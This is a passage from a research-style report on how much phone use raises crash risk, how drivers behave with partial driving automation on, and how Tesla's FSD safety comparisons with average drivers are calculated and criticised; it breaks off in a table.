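People who use phones at the wheel may also crash more for other reasons, such as youth or a taste for risk, which would make phone use look more dangerous than it is. Differences between drivers can also make a distraction look safer than it is. Virginia Tech's press release *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016), about the work of Dingus and colleagues, reports that drivers interacting with a child in the back seat had a lower risk than the baseline. This is probably because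 people with children in the car drive more carefully, not because turning to a child improves their driving.

Owens and colleagues dealt with this by comparing drivers with themselves, so that anything constant about a driver, such as age or skill, cancels out. Epidemiologists call this a case-crossover design. For each crash, they looked for up to four six-second segments of driving from the previous three months in which the same driver had not crashed. The segments had to match the crash in time of day, speed, type of road, traffic, light and weather. They found 1,749 matching segments for 566 crashes.

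Their estimates are much lower than those of Dingus and colleagues, although both used SHRP 2.

| Activity | Dingus and colleagues | Owens and colleagues (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Texting | 6.1 | 2.2 (1.1–4.6) |
| Dialling | 12.2 | Too few cases |
| Reaching for or answering the phone | 4.8 | 1.9 (0.4–7.8) |
| Browsing | 2.7 | 0.7 (0.2–2.0) |
| Talking on a handheld phone | 2.2 | 1.2 (0.5–2.7) |

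Texting is the only single activity in the right-hand column with a statistically significant effect. Owens and colleagues also compared texting with all driving without texting, whatever else the driver was doing, and got almost the same odds ratio with a narrower interval (2.2, 1.4–3.4). All activities that involve looking at or handling the phone have a combined odds ratio of 1.8 (1.0–3.3). A doubling of risk is therefore fairly well supported, and a sixfold increase looks too high for the average texting driver.

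Owens and colleagues attribute the lower figures mainly to the closer matching. An earlier project supports this explanation. Its researchers analysed the same crashes and near-crashes in two ways, comparing drivers with other drivers and with themselves. The odds ratio for complex side activities was 3.1 in the comparison with other drivers and 2.1 in the comparison with themselves. For moderately complex activities, it was 2.1 and 1.3.

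Some studies that compared drivers with themselves have still produced high estimates. In 1997, Redelmeier and Tibshirani used phone records to compare the minutes before a crash with the same time on the previous day, and found that talking on a phone roughly quadrupled the risk of a crash. McEvoy and colleagues got a similar result in 2005 for crashes that put drivers in hospital. Neither study had video, so the researchers could not match traffic or weather or see whether the person was driving at the earlier time. Redelmeier and Tibshirani believed that half of their drivers were driving then. In SHRP 2, the same driver was on the road at the same time the day before in only 9% of cases. Owens and colleagues suspect that the older studies included some people who were not driving in the comparison period, and Young argues that this made talking look more dangerous than it was.

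The case-crossover figures also have weaknesses. The researchers found no matching segments for 24% of eligible crashes, often because the driver was on an unfamiliar type of road or out at an unusual hour. Drivers under 25 account for 55% of the crashes in the analysis, compared with about 23% of drivers in crashes nationally.

### Why texting is riskier than talking

Texting takes the driver's eyes off the road, so it should add the most risk when the driver has to notice something ahead, and the crash data fit this. Owens and colleagues found an odds ratio of 7.8 for running into the car in front while looking at or handling a phone, and 3.2 for running off the road. The 7.8 estimate comes from only 20 crashes with a phone in use, and its confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 37. The ratio for all crashes is lower partly because it includes crashes the driver could do little about, such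 as being hit from behind.

Owens and colleagues describe an on-road experiment in which drivers solving maths problems over a hands-free phone looked more at the road in front and less at everything else. That may help them see a car braking ahead, but they are more likely to miss one coming from the side.

Simulator studies show that phone conversations impair driving, yet naturalistic studies mostly find little or no added crash risk. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety research institute, suggests self-regulation as one explanation. On real roads, people tend to use the phone when driving is easy, while in a simulator the researcher usually tells them when to. If this is right, the low odds ratio comes from calls that drivers chose to make in easy conditions, and a call at a busy junction could be much more dangerous.

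Fitch, Soccolich and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of hand held and hands free cell phone use*, studied people who said they talked on the phone while driving at least once a day. These drivers were on calls for 10.6% of their driving time. Talking did not raise their rate of crashes, near-crashes and lesser conflicts, but handling the phone did. A handheld call may therefore be risky mainly because the driver has to pick up the phone and dial.

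The risk of hands-free calls is harder to judge. SWOV cites an analysis of the 905 SHRP 2 crashes that found an odds ratio of 0.4 for hands-free talking (interval 0.1 to 1.6). Owens and colleagues found a hands-free call before only two of their 566 crashes. These data don't show that hands-free calls cause as many crashes as texting, but they include too few cases to show that the calls are safe.

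### From relative risk to a share of crashes

A very risky activity can cause few crashes if it is rare. Dingus and colleagues found that dialling had the highest odds ratio, but Owens and colleagues saw dialling in only 5 of their 1,749 segments of ordinary driving. The attributable fraction accounts for both risk and frequency.

Let p be the share of driving time that people spend on the phone, R the relative risk of using it, and r the crash rate when they are not using it. Drivers crash at the rate r for most of the time and at R × r for the share p, so their average rate is r × (1 + p(R − 1)). Without phones it would be r. Dividing the difference by the average gives

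attributable fraction = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

NDSC's *Risk Estimate Model* (2020), a guide to estimating the share of crashes that phones cause, uses an equivalent formula.

Suppose drivers are on the phone 4.5% of the time and phone use triples their crash rate during that time. Then p(R − 1) is 0.045 × 2, or 0.09, and the attributable fraction is 0.09 / 1.09, or about 8%. Phone use therefore adds 9 crashes to every 100 that would happen anyway.

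### Where the 6% comes from

Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) derived the 6% estimate in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, a report for NHTSA on what crashes cost the country. They thought model driving was the wrong baseline for a national estimate. At their request, the Virginia Tech researchers who had coded the SHRP 2 video repeated the analysis on 1,100 crashes, with normal driving as the baseline. Blincoe and colleagues also adjusted for age, because SHRP 2 had recruited extra young and old drivers.

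The adjusted odds ratio for phone use was 1.82, and drivers were using phones before 13.59% of crashes. If using a phone multiplies crash risk by 1.82, then 45% of those crashes (1 − 1/1.82) would not have happened without it. That is 6.1% of all crashes (13.59% × 45%).

The formula above gives nearly the same result when applied to ordinary driving. Drivers in their twenties used a phone during 14.9% of ordinary driving, compared with 1.0% for those aged 65 and over. Weighting the age groups by the miles they drive gives a p of 7.7%, and with R at 1.82 the attributable fraction is 6.0%. The agreement confirms the arithmetic but not the data, because both calculations use the same videos.

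The estimate for phones ranges from 2.5% to 9.2% when calculated from the lower and upper limits of the odds ratios, as Blincoe and colleagues did for all distraction. Drivers aged 30 to 64 drive 70% of the miles, and the interval for their odds ratio (1.59) just includes 1, which would mean no effect. The age adjustment may also make the estimate too low, because Blincoe and colleagues weighted phone use before crashes by each age group's share of miles, and young drivers use phones more and have more crashes per mile than others.

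The cameras also filmed only one driver in each crash. If everyone gave up phones, the volunteers would avoid some crashes caused by other people's phone use, so their crashes would probably fall by more than 6%. But the effect of a driver's own phone use is more useful for judging driver assistance, because a car with the system on still shares the road with people who are texting.

Working backwards from the 6% gives a tentative estimate of the current relative risk. For an attributable fraction of 6%, p(R − 1) must be 0.06 / 0.94, or about 0.064. Roadside observers in 2024 saw at most 6.4% of drivers using a handheld phone. Taking p as 0.064 gives an R − 1 of about 1, which would mean that handheld phone use doubles the crash risk.

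That result is plausible, but it is not new evidence about risk. The 6% comes from videos recorded between 2010 and 2013, while the 6.4% is for June 2024. The SHRP 2 cameras filmed day and night, mostly in moving cars, whereas the roadside observers looked only at stopped cars in daylight. The definitions also differ, because Blincoe and colleagues counted reaching for a phone and dialling by voice. NHTSA warns that phone use seen from the roadside does not indicate how common distraction is in crashes.

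The table shows how much the attributable fraction depends on the figures that go into it.

| Share of driving on the phone (p) | R = 1.8 | R = 3 | R = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (phone in motion, insurance customers, 2024) | 1.8% | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| 4.5% (handling a device, roadside, 2024) | 3.5% | 8.3% | 10.5% |
| 6.4% (handling or phone to ear, roadside, 2024) | 4.9% | 11.3% | 14.3% |
| 7.7% (SHRP 2, 2010–2013) | 5.8% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

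The column for 1.8 deserves the most weight. The 3.6 is Dingus and colleagues' estimate for all handheld use, and it compares phone users with model drivers, who are alert and undistracted. The formula assumes that every driver who is off the phone crashes at the lower rate r, but many of those drivers are eating, adjusting the radio or tired, so the figures in the 3.6 column are too high.

Every figure in the table also assumes that drivers who put down the phone would drive like others who are not using one. Earlier research by IIHS and its sister organisation, described in IIHS's *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction*, casts doubt on this because it found that phone and texting bans reduced phone use but not crashes. Drivers may have replaced the phone with another distraction, or phone use may have fallen too little to affect crash totals noticeably. An attributable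 fraction of 6% is therefore better read as an estimate of how much phone use contributes to crashes today than as a forecast of how many crashes a ban would prevent.

### Phones as a share of all distraction

Blincoe and colleagues used the same method for all distraction. After the age adjustment, coders had seen a distraction before 66% of crashes and the odds ratio was 1.79, so 29% of crashes were attributable to distraction (range 16% to 38%). These are the crashes that would not have happened without distraction. NHTSA has described distraction as being "involved in" 29% of crashes, but the figure for involvement is 66%.

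The category is broad. It includes singing, smoking, drinking coffee, looking at a pedestrian and talking to a passenger, and drivers were doing something in the category during 52.8% of ordinary driving. Some of these activities may not be harmful. The odds ratio for interacting with other people in the car was 0.87, which does not differ significantly from 1. The group that includes eating, reaching for objects and looking at things outside had an odds ratio of 1.88, about the same as phone use, and was far more common.

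The 29% is more than three times the share of deaths that police link to distraction, but some independent evidence supports a figure of that size. NHTSA cites in-depth investigations of fatal crashes in Norway from 2011 to 2015, which found that inattention by the driver at fault contributed to almost a third. Inattention can include daydreaming, which cannot be seen on camera, so the two measures differ. The American estimate of 10,546 deaths from distraction in 2019 is weaker than the estimate for crashes, because Blincoe and colleagues applied the 29% to all road deaths even though SHRP 2 recorded no fatal crashes. They found similar odds ratios for minor and more serious crashes, but the ratio for fatal crashes could still differ.

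Phone use thus probably explains between 2% and 10% of the average driver's crash rate. On the central estimates, phones account for only about a fifth of the crashes that distraction causes, so most of the difference in crash risk between the average driver and an undistracted one comes from other distractions.

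## Phone use while driver assistance is on

Drivers may pick up their phones more often when the car is steering, because it feels safer, or less often, because a camera monitors them. Field researchers have mostly found that drivers do other things more often when driver assistance is on, especially once they are used to it. The evidence for phone use is weaker. By the final two weeks of the most detailed trial, only one of three groups of drivers was clearly handling phones more with the system on.

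### Filming the same drivers with the system on and off

In that trial, IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent 29 volunteers in the Boston area a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks each. After about 90 minutes of training, they drove it as they would their own car and used Volvo's Pilot Assist when they liked. Pilot Assist steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep hold of the wheel. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) compared what the volunteers did with the system on and off. A journal published the work in September 2025 as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*.

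Coders watched video from inside the car and noted, second by second, whether the driver was busy with a phone, the car's controls, food, another object or grooming. The researchers call all of this visual-manual activity. They analysed 139 hours of driving on highways at more than 25 miles an hour.

Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the trial, so the researchers split the volunteers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B after the first and group C after both. For group C, the researchers also recruited people by how many highway miles they drove and emphasized the system's benefits more in training. It is unclear which of these changes made group C behave differently.

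The table gives the share of driving time that each activity took up. "Off" means that the driver was controlling both steering and speed.

| Group and weeks | Hours with system on | All visual-manual activity, off | All visual-manual activity, on | Handling a phone, off | Handling a phone, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.7% | 6.3% |
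| B, weeks 1–2 | 2.4 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 0.6 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 18.0 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 7.9 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

In the last two weeks, all three groups did more visual-manual activity with Pilot Assist on than off. Groups A and B at first did less of it with the system on, which suggests they were cautious until they trusted it. Group C did about twice as much with it on from the beginning. Only group B's difference in the last two weeks and group C's in the first two are statistically significant.

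IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time with partial automation on. That figure is for the nine people in group C, who were also distracted 15% to 19% of the time with it off. A news report, *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech*, wrongly applied the figure to all 29 volunteers. The figure also includes eating, grooming and pressing the car's buttons, so it is not a rate of phone use.

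### How much of the distraction was phones

Phone handling increased most clearly in group A. In the last two weeks, these drivers' odds of handling a phone were 3.4 times as high with Pilot Assist on as with it off (95% interval 1.5 to 7.3). But they used the system for only about an hour in total during those weeks. They handled a phone for 6.3% of that time, which is less than four minutes, or about seven episodes at the average length of 33 seconds.

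Group B did not handle a phone with the system on in the last two weeks, but that covers barely half an hour of driving. The extra activity in this group was eating, grooming and similar tasks. In group C, the odds of handling a phone were 1.6 times as high with the system on in the first two weeks (1.1 to 2.5), with no difference after that. Pooling all three groups by hours driven, drivers handled a phone for about 0.9% of the time with Pilot Assist on and 0.6% with it off. With so few drivers, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

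Both rates are well below the 4.5% that roadside observers recorded in 2024. The observers watched stopped cars, while the Volvos were moving at highway speed and their drivers knew about the cameras.

Handling does not include simply holding a phone, which is where group C stands out. Coders saw these drivers holding a phone for 9.0% of their driving time, or about 6.7 of 74.3 hours. Reagan and colleagues do not report how much of this happened with Pilot Assist on, but a minimum can be calculated from their other figures. All use of phones and car controls with the system off came to about 4.2 hours, so at least 2.5 hours of the holding happened with it on. That is at least 9.7% of the time with Pilot Assist on, compared with at most 8.6% of the time without it. The real difference is probably larger, because these limits assume that all use of electronics with the system off consisted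 of holding a phone. A driver holding a phone may not be looking at it, but has only one hand free for the wheel and a screen within easy reach.

Some of group C's difference may come from which drivers used the system. In the first two weeks, its members used electronics 24.2% of the time with Pilot Assist on and 7.7% with it off, an odds ratio of 3.8. The ratio is 2.0, with an interval from 0.8 to 4.8, in the researchers' statistical model, which accounts for repeated observations of the same driver. The most likely explanation for the lower ratio is that some people who used electronics a lot also used Pilot Assist a lot.

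The cars also had adaptive cruise control, which does not steer. Its effects were smaller and less consistent than those of Pilot Assist, so automated steering may be what frees drivers to do other things.

Group A's ten drivers had already appeared in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), so the two publications are not independent evidence. IIHS later corrected errors in the video coding and reported that drivers using Pilot Assist were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel, after a month as at the start. Before the correction, it had reported that they were more than twice as likely. The 2020 article also describes ten people who drove a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control. They looked at or picked up a phone more often when the system was on, but did not text more as they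 got used to it. IIHS left these data out of the corrected analysis because it had not checked them as thoroughly.

### Reminders on Tesla's Autopilot

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports a second IIHS and AgeLab trial, this one of Tesla's older driver-assistance system, Autopilot. Fourteen people who had never used such a system drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention reminders, roughly one every three miles. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through the steering wheel.

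Nearly all the reminders (3,786) stopped at the first stage, a silent message on the screen. The other 72 escalated to audible alerts, and in 16 cases the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. One person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, while escalated reminders became 64% less frequent. The drivers learned how the reminders worked and increasingly fitted other activities around them. In the periods around first-stage reminders, the share of time they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 percentage points, as did the share they spent looking away from the road and the car's display. The reminders therefore prevented some long lapses of attention but allowed more short ones. IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure.

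This trial cannot show whether Autopilot increased phone use. The researchers coded behaviour only within about ten seconds of a reminder and made no comparison with unassisted driving. They also grouped phones with food, grooming and other objects in most of their results.

The trial shows that a count of reminders can be misleading. In about half of the first-stage cases where coders could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel. That share fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth, while reminders rose by only a quarter, from an estimated 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles. Together, these figures imply that reminders to drivers with both hands off the wheel, the behaviour the reminders were meant to catch, more than tripled, from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles.

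### Hands-free systems and cameras

Unlike a steering sensor, a camera can detect a driver looking down at a phone. Phone use might therefore be lower with systems that monitor the driver with a camera, such as FSD (Supervised) or General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise.

In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of Super Cruise, Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, people said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted, according to CBS News. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that Super Cruise and Autopilot users were more likely than ProPILOT users to do things that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. IIHS thinks design and marketing contributed to the difference. But people who want to do other things at the wheel may be more likely to buy a hands-free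 system, which could explain some of it.

Drivers may also pay more attention with driver assistance on, at least at first. In the AAA Foundation's *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, researchers measured how quickly drivers responded to a signal with and without a Level 2 system on. The results suggested that drivers' workload was higher with the system on, possibly because they were watching the road and the system more closely. After six to eight weeks with the cars, their attention with the system on had fallen significantly on the simpler type of highway. *A multi-method approach* also reports that drivers took on more secondary tasks and received more warnings as they gained experience. Groups A and B in the Volvo trial also started out careful and became less so, so a test drive with new users is a poor guide to how owners behave.

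Some mental activity may help a supervising driver, because watching a car drive itself is dull. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), people supervised a semi-automated car while holding a conversation, doing a memory task or doing nothing else. How well they took over depended mainly on the hazard and much less on whether they had a task. This is a reason not to assume that every distraction makes supervision worse. But both tasks left the driver's eyes free, so the result is weak evidence about texting.

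### What Tesla gave European regulators

Tesla has far more data than any of these researchers. In its dossier for European approval, it counted 513 million lane changes that FSD (Supervised) made in North America between 6 October and 5 December 2025. In the seven seconds before each lane change, the car had issued an attention warning in 2.5% of cases, and a warning to look at the road in 0.6%. Tesla concludes that drivers "remain highly attentive".

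The dossier gives no equivalent figure for manual driving, so it is unclear from these percentages whether drivers were more or less attentive with the system on. Elsewhere in the same study, Tesla does compare manual and system-driven lane changes on minor collisions and emergency braking.

The warnings are also a poor measure of phone use. In about three-quarters of the lane changes with a warning, the warning was only about the driver's hands. A driver could get that kind of warning without touching a phone, and phone use doesn't always set off a warning. Suppose two people each spend six minutes of an hour's drive on their phones. One reads long messages and sets off several warnings, while the other takes many short looks and sets off none. A count of warnings would make the second driver look perfectly attentive.

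The number of warnings also depends on the monitor's settings. If Tesla lets drivers look away for longer before warning them, there will be fewer warnings even if drivers' habits stay the same. Nearly all of these data predate Musk's December 2025 statement that drivers could text in some traffic. If Tesla has loosened the monitor since then, warnings could have fallen while phone use rose.

Lane changes are also an unrepresentative sample of driving. The 2.5% would not include someone who texts for ten miles in one lane and puts the phone down before the car changes lanes. Converting Tesla's percentages into a share of driving time would require knowing what drivers were doing between lane changes.

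Another part of the dossier compares manual driving with driving on FSD (Supervised). Tesla used the cabin camera to track where drivers looked in the five seconds before 28,307 lane changes in Europe, 12,294 of them manual and 16,013 with the system on. Drivers made at least one "relevant safety check", meaning a look at a mirror, a side window or the car's screen, before 92.4% of lane changes to the left with the system on and 90.7% with it off. For lane changes to the right, the figures were 91.8% and 81.4%. Tesla also reports that drivers looked down less with the system on, which is the closest the dossier comes to evidence of less phone use.

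This comparison is much more informative than the warning count because it uses the same camera and the same definition for both kinds of driving. But the drivers were Tesla engineering drivers, who have a strong reason not to text while testing a car for their employer. Tesla says that demonstration drives with people who were not trained safety drivers gave consistent results, but people on a demonstration drive are also likely to be more careful than usual. Counting glances at the screen as safety checks also favours the system if drivers look at the screen more when the car is choosing the manoeuvre.

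Tesla's study "Driver Distraction & Fatigue" compares only fatigue. On North American highways in 2025, the camera detected 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles with FSD (Supervised) on and 1.34 in manual driving, an incidence rate ratio of 0.333. A driver absorbed in a phone is unlikely to look sleepy, so fewer fatigue events could accompany either more or less phone use.

The result calls for caution even as evidence about fatigue. It covers 1.6 million miles with the system on, out of the 1.2 billion highway miles that Tesla reports for the year, and Tesla does not explain the selection alongside the figures. The comparison also does not control for time of day, which affects sleepiness. *A multi-method approach* found no effect of driver assistance on fatigue in everyday driving.

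RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, gave FSD (Supervised) provisional approval in 2026. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, asked RDW how reliably the monitor detects a driver holding a smartphone and how it responds. It also asked how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers would come to over-rely on the system over weeks or months. Tesla's figures on warnings, gaze and fatigue do not provide this information.

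### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison must first look at the same drivers with the system on and off. Suppose one person uses a phone for 10% of driving time and another for 1%, whether or not the system is on. Both drive the same amount, but the first has the system on for 80% of the time and the second for 20%. Phone use will then take up 8.2% of the driving with the system on and 2.8% of the driving with it off. The system will appear to nearly triple phone use, although it has no effect on either driver. If the driver who uses a phone less had the system on more, it would appear to reduce phone use.

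The roads and traffic also have to match, because drivers choose when to turn the system on. Reagan and colleagues limited the comparison to highways, which removes part of this problem but still mixes empty highways with crowded ones.

Researchers also need to measure phone use the same way with assistance on and off. The simplest way would be for the same camera to record how many seconds the driver spends looking at or handling a phone, whether or not the car issues a warning. Carmakers already have much of the equipment. Tesla's gaze and fatigue figures show that its camera can assess people driving manually. Subaru's DriverFocus camera system can also monitor drivers when assistance is off. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025) surveyed 3,475 owners for *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, and 87% said they had the system on for most or all of their drives.

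The phone's own sensors are an alternative that does not depend on the carmaker. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) used data from safe-driving apps to check what people were doing in the 30 seconds before a crash. Drivers were using their phones before 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes, while police recorded phone use in less than 1% of the same crashes. The app figures include phones unlocked only to show a map. If researchers matched such data with the car's record of when driver assistance was on, they could compare phone use in thousands of cars without filming anyone.

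The Volvo trial meets most of these requirements, but it had only 29 drivers, and they decided when to turn the system on. A stronger experiment would make the system unavailable on randomly chosen days and compare total phone use on those days with total phone use on the others. That comparison would also include phone use by people who switch the system off to text. The experiment should run for at least a couple of months, since drivers' behaviour was still changing after two weeks in the Volvo trial.

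### Relying on the system too much

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious crashes, concluded on 31 March 2026 that two fatal crashes happened partly because drivers relied too much on Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system and failed to supervise it properly (NTSB, 2026).

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two fatal crashes. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stopped car on the highway at 75 miles an hour, killing the stopped car's driver. The Ford's driver had repeatedly looked at its infotainment screen. In Philadelphia eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars at 72 miles an hour in a 45-mile-an-hour work zone, killing both of their drivers. The data show no braking or steering by the driver or the system before either impact. In both cases,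 the driver of a car just ahead of the Ford had seen the obstacle and swerved around it.

Phone use was probably one of several factors in the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB gives the probable cause as the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, together with distraction, "likely from cell phone use". It attributes the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. The driver was also speeding. An impaired driver might well have crashed even without the phone or BlueCruise.

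The investigators found that Ford's monitor could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at an object held in front of it, so the driver in Philadelphia could have used a phone without getting a warning. In San Antonio, the monitor did not add up repeated looks away from the road. Ford's monitors were among the better ones in IIHS's 2024 safeguard tests and came very close to meeting all the requirements for detecting inattentive drivers. If even a good monitor can miss a phone in the driver's line of sight, a low number of warnings is weak evidence that drivers are not using their phones.

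Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, went further, saying that drivers with these systems on are much more likely than others to focus on their phones or infotainment screens, according to Associated Press' *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety* (2026). The Volvo trial supports her on distraction in general, but its evidence on phones is mixed. The two crashes show how overreliance can kill, but they can't show how common it is, since the NTSB investigated them because people had died.

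Overreliance can also cause a crash when the system is off. In July 2026, Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers football team, was seriously injured when his Tesla veered into oncoming traffic. He takes the blame in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Kyle Shanahan says car crash was his fault, accident was reported wrong* (2026). Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* reports that he had used Full Self-Driving for years, wrongly assumed it was on and bent down to pick up his phone. He said that at 20 miles an hour with the system driving, "I honestly have zero worries."

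Reports differ on whether Autopilot was on when Kyle Shanahan took his eyes off the road before his crash. TMZ's *Kyle Shanahan Says Tesla Was on Autopilot When He Crashed* (2026) reports his claim that it was. If Carscoops is right that it was off, a comparison based on the car's records would count this as phone use during manual driving, even though he reached for the phone because he thought the car was driving itself.

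## How manufacturers compare driver assistance with the average driver

Tesla has claimed at different times that cars using its driver assistance crash between a seventh and a tenth as often as the average American driver. The difference is much smaller when they are compared with other Teslas. With FSD (Supervised) on, Teslas go about two and a half times as far between major collisions as newer Teslas driven manually, and about twice as far on the same types of road. The larger differences come mostly from comparing Teslas with much older cars and from including milder crashes in the human total.

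### How Tesla calculates the ratio

Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said in July 2025 that a car on FSD was ten times safer, and board chair Robyn Denholm repeated the claim in November. According to Reuters, the number came from data that combined FSD (Supervised) with Autopilot, which Tesla intended only for highways. InsideEVs reports that Teslas on Autopilot went 7.44 million miles per crash in the first quarter of 2025. Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation in November 2025, and Musk showed shareholders a chart claiming "85% less crashes". At the same meeting, he said Tesla would look closely at the safety statistics before allowing drivers to text.

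Tesla claims "7x fewer major and minor collisions" on its product page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. By November 2026 the company was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of Tesla.

All the recent versions compare miles driven per collision. Tesla counts a collision as "major" if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as the explosive charge that tightens a seat belt. A collision is "minor" if it sets off none of these but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The cars send the data automatically, and Tesla counts collisions regardless of who was to blame. Phil Koopman calls this good practice in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, an otherwise scathing critique from November 2025.

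Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the counts used to calculate the ratio, as of February 2026. The Tesla rows cover the United States and Canada.

| Group | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD (Supervised) on | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | over 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million |
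| Teslas driven manually, without these features | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings. Most Teslas without these features are early cars that never had them, rather than new cars with the features switched off.

The top figure is about 8 times the bottom one. That ratio is the product of three others: older Teslas go 1.3 times as far between major collisions as the US average, newer Teslas go 2.6 times as far as older ones, and Teslas with FSD on go 2.4 times as far as newer ones driven manually. Only the last compares driving with the system on to manual driving in fairly similar cars.

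For the US average, Tesla divides the Federal Highway Administration's estimate of all miles driven by the number of vehicles in crashes covered by NHTSA's Crash Investigation Sampling System. The system covers police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle has to be towed. Tesla is right to count vehicles, because it also counts its own collisions by car. But if one car in a two-car crash is towed and the other drives away with a dented bumper, both are added to the US total. That total is almost half the number of drivers in all police-reported crashes in 2024 (10.9 million), so many of these "major" collisions can't have been very severe.

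Tesla's reasons for choosing this series are sensible but limited. Most crashes in NHTSA's broader sample of police-reported crashes are minor (about 72% involved only property damage in 2023), while its fatality records leave out nearly all crashes that set off an airbag. Crashes in which a vehicle is towed fall somewhere between the two in severity.

The claim of "7x fewer" minor collisions has a weaker basis, because Tesla has no national count of minor collisions in the US. Tesla assumes that minor collisions outnumber major ones by the same factor for all American drivers as for people driving Teslas manually. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) reports that Teslas go 1.6 million miles between minor collisions with FSD on and 717,000 miles when driven manually, a ratio of 2.2. Manually driven Teslas also go 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the US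 average. Multiplying the two ratios gives a little over 7. Tesla uses a similar method to split the US average between highways and other roads, based on the pattern in its own fleet. Any error in the average for major collisions therefore affects the other claims too.

### Airbags and tow trucks

Reuters published an investigation of these statistics in May 2026, after asking 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method. Ten called the result misleading marketing. Of the errors they identified whose size is known, the largest is that Tesla counts its own crashes only if a restraint deployed, while the American figure includes every vehicle in a crash where at least one was towed. Many cars need towing after crashes too mild to set off an airbag.

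The federal data that Tesla used also record whether airbags deployed, which allows a closer comparison. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, made that comparison for Reuters and found that Teslas using driver assistance went about three times as far between airbag crashes as the average vehicle, not ten times. Two other researchers checked his work and agreed. Benedetti warned that this does not mean FSD is three times safer, because the comparison has other flaws that his correction does not fix.

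His calculation applies to the older figures, which included Autopilot. If a similar correction holds for the 2026 numbers, the average American vehicle would go roughly 2 million miles between airbag crashes, and the ratio for FSD would fall from 8 to about 2.7. Newer Teslas that people drive themselves, which go 2.2 million miles between such crashes, would be about average.

That last result is surprising for such new cars, and it may be partly unfair to Tesla. Tesla's count includes crashes that set off a seat-belt tightener but no airbag. Tesla also receives crash reports automatically from its cars, whereas the federal series includes only crashes reported to the police. Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The unreported share must be lower for crashes in which an airbag deployed, but the true American rate is still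 somewhat higher than the recorded one. Benedetti's threefold figure is therefore approximate, but it is much closer to a like-for-like comparison than Tesla's.

### Newer cars, older cars

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, according to S&P Global figures that Reuters cites. Most carmakers have added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring to their cars in recent years, so other new cars share part of Tesla's advantage over the average. "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters.

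Reuters does not estimate how much of the ratio comes from age, but Tesla's evidence for European regulators gives some idea. It compares the rate of major collisions for cars using FSD on the company's Hardware 4 computer with the rates for two groups of manually driven Teslas. The rates below are for North America from January to October 2025.

| Type of road | FSD on, per million miles | Newer Teslas, manual | Older Teslas, manual | FSD compared with newer | FSD compared with older |
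|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 45% fewer | 82% fewer |
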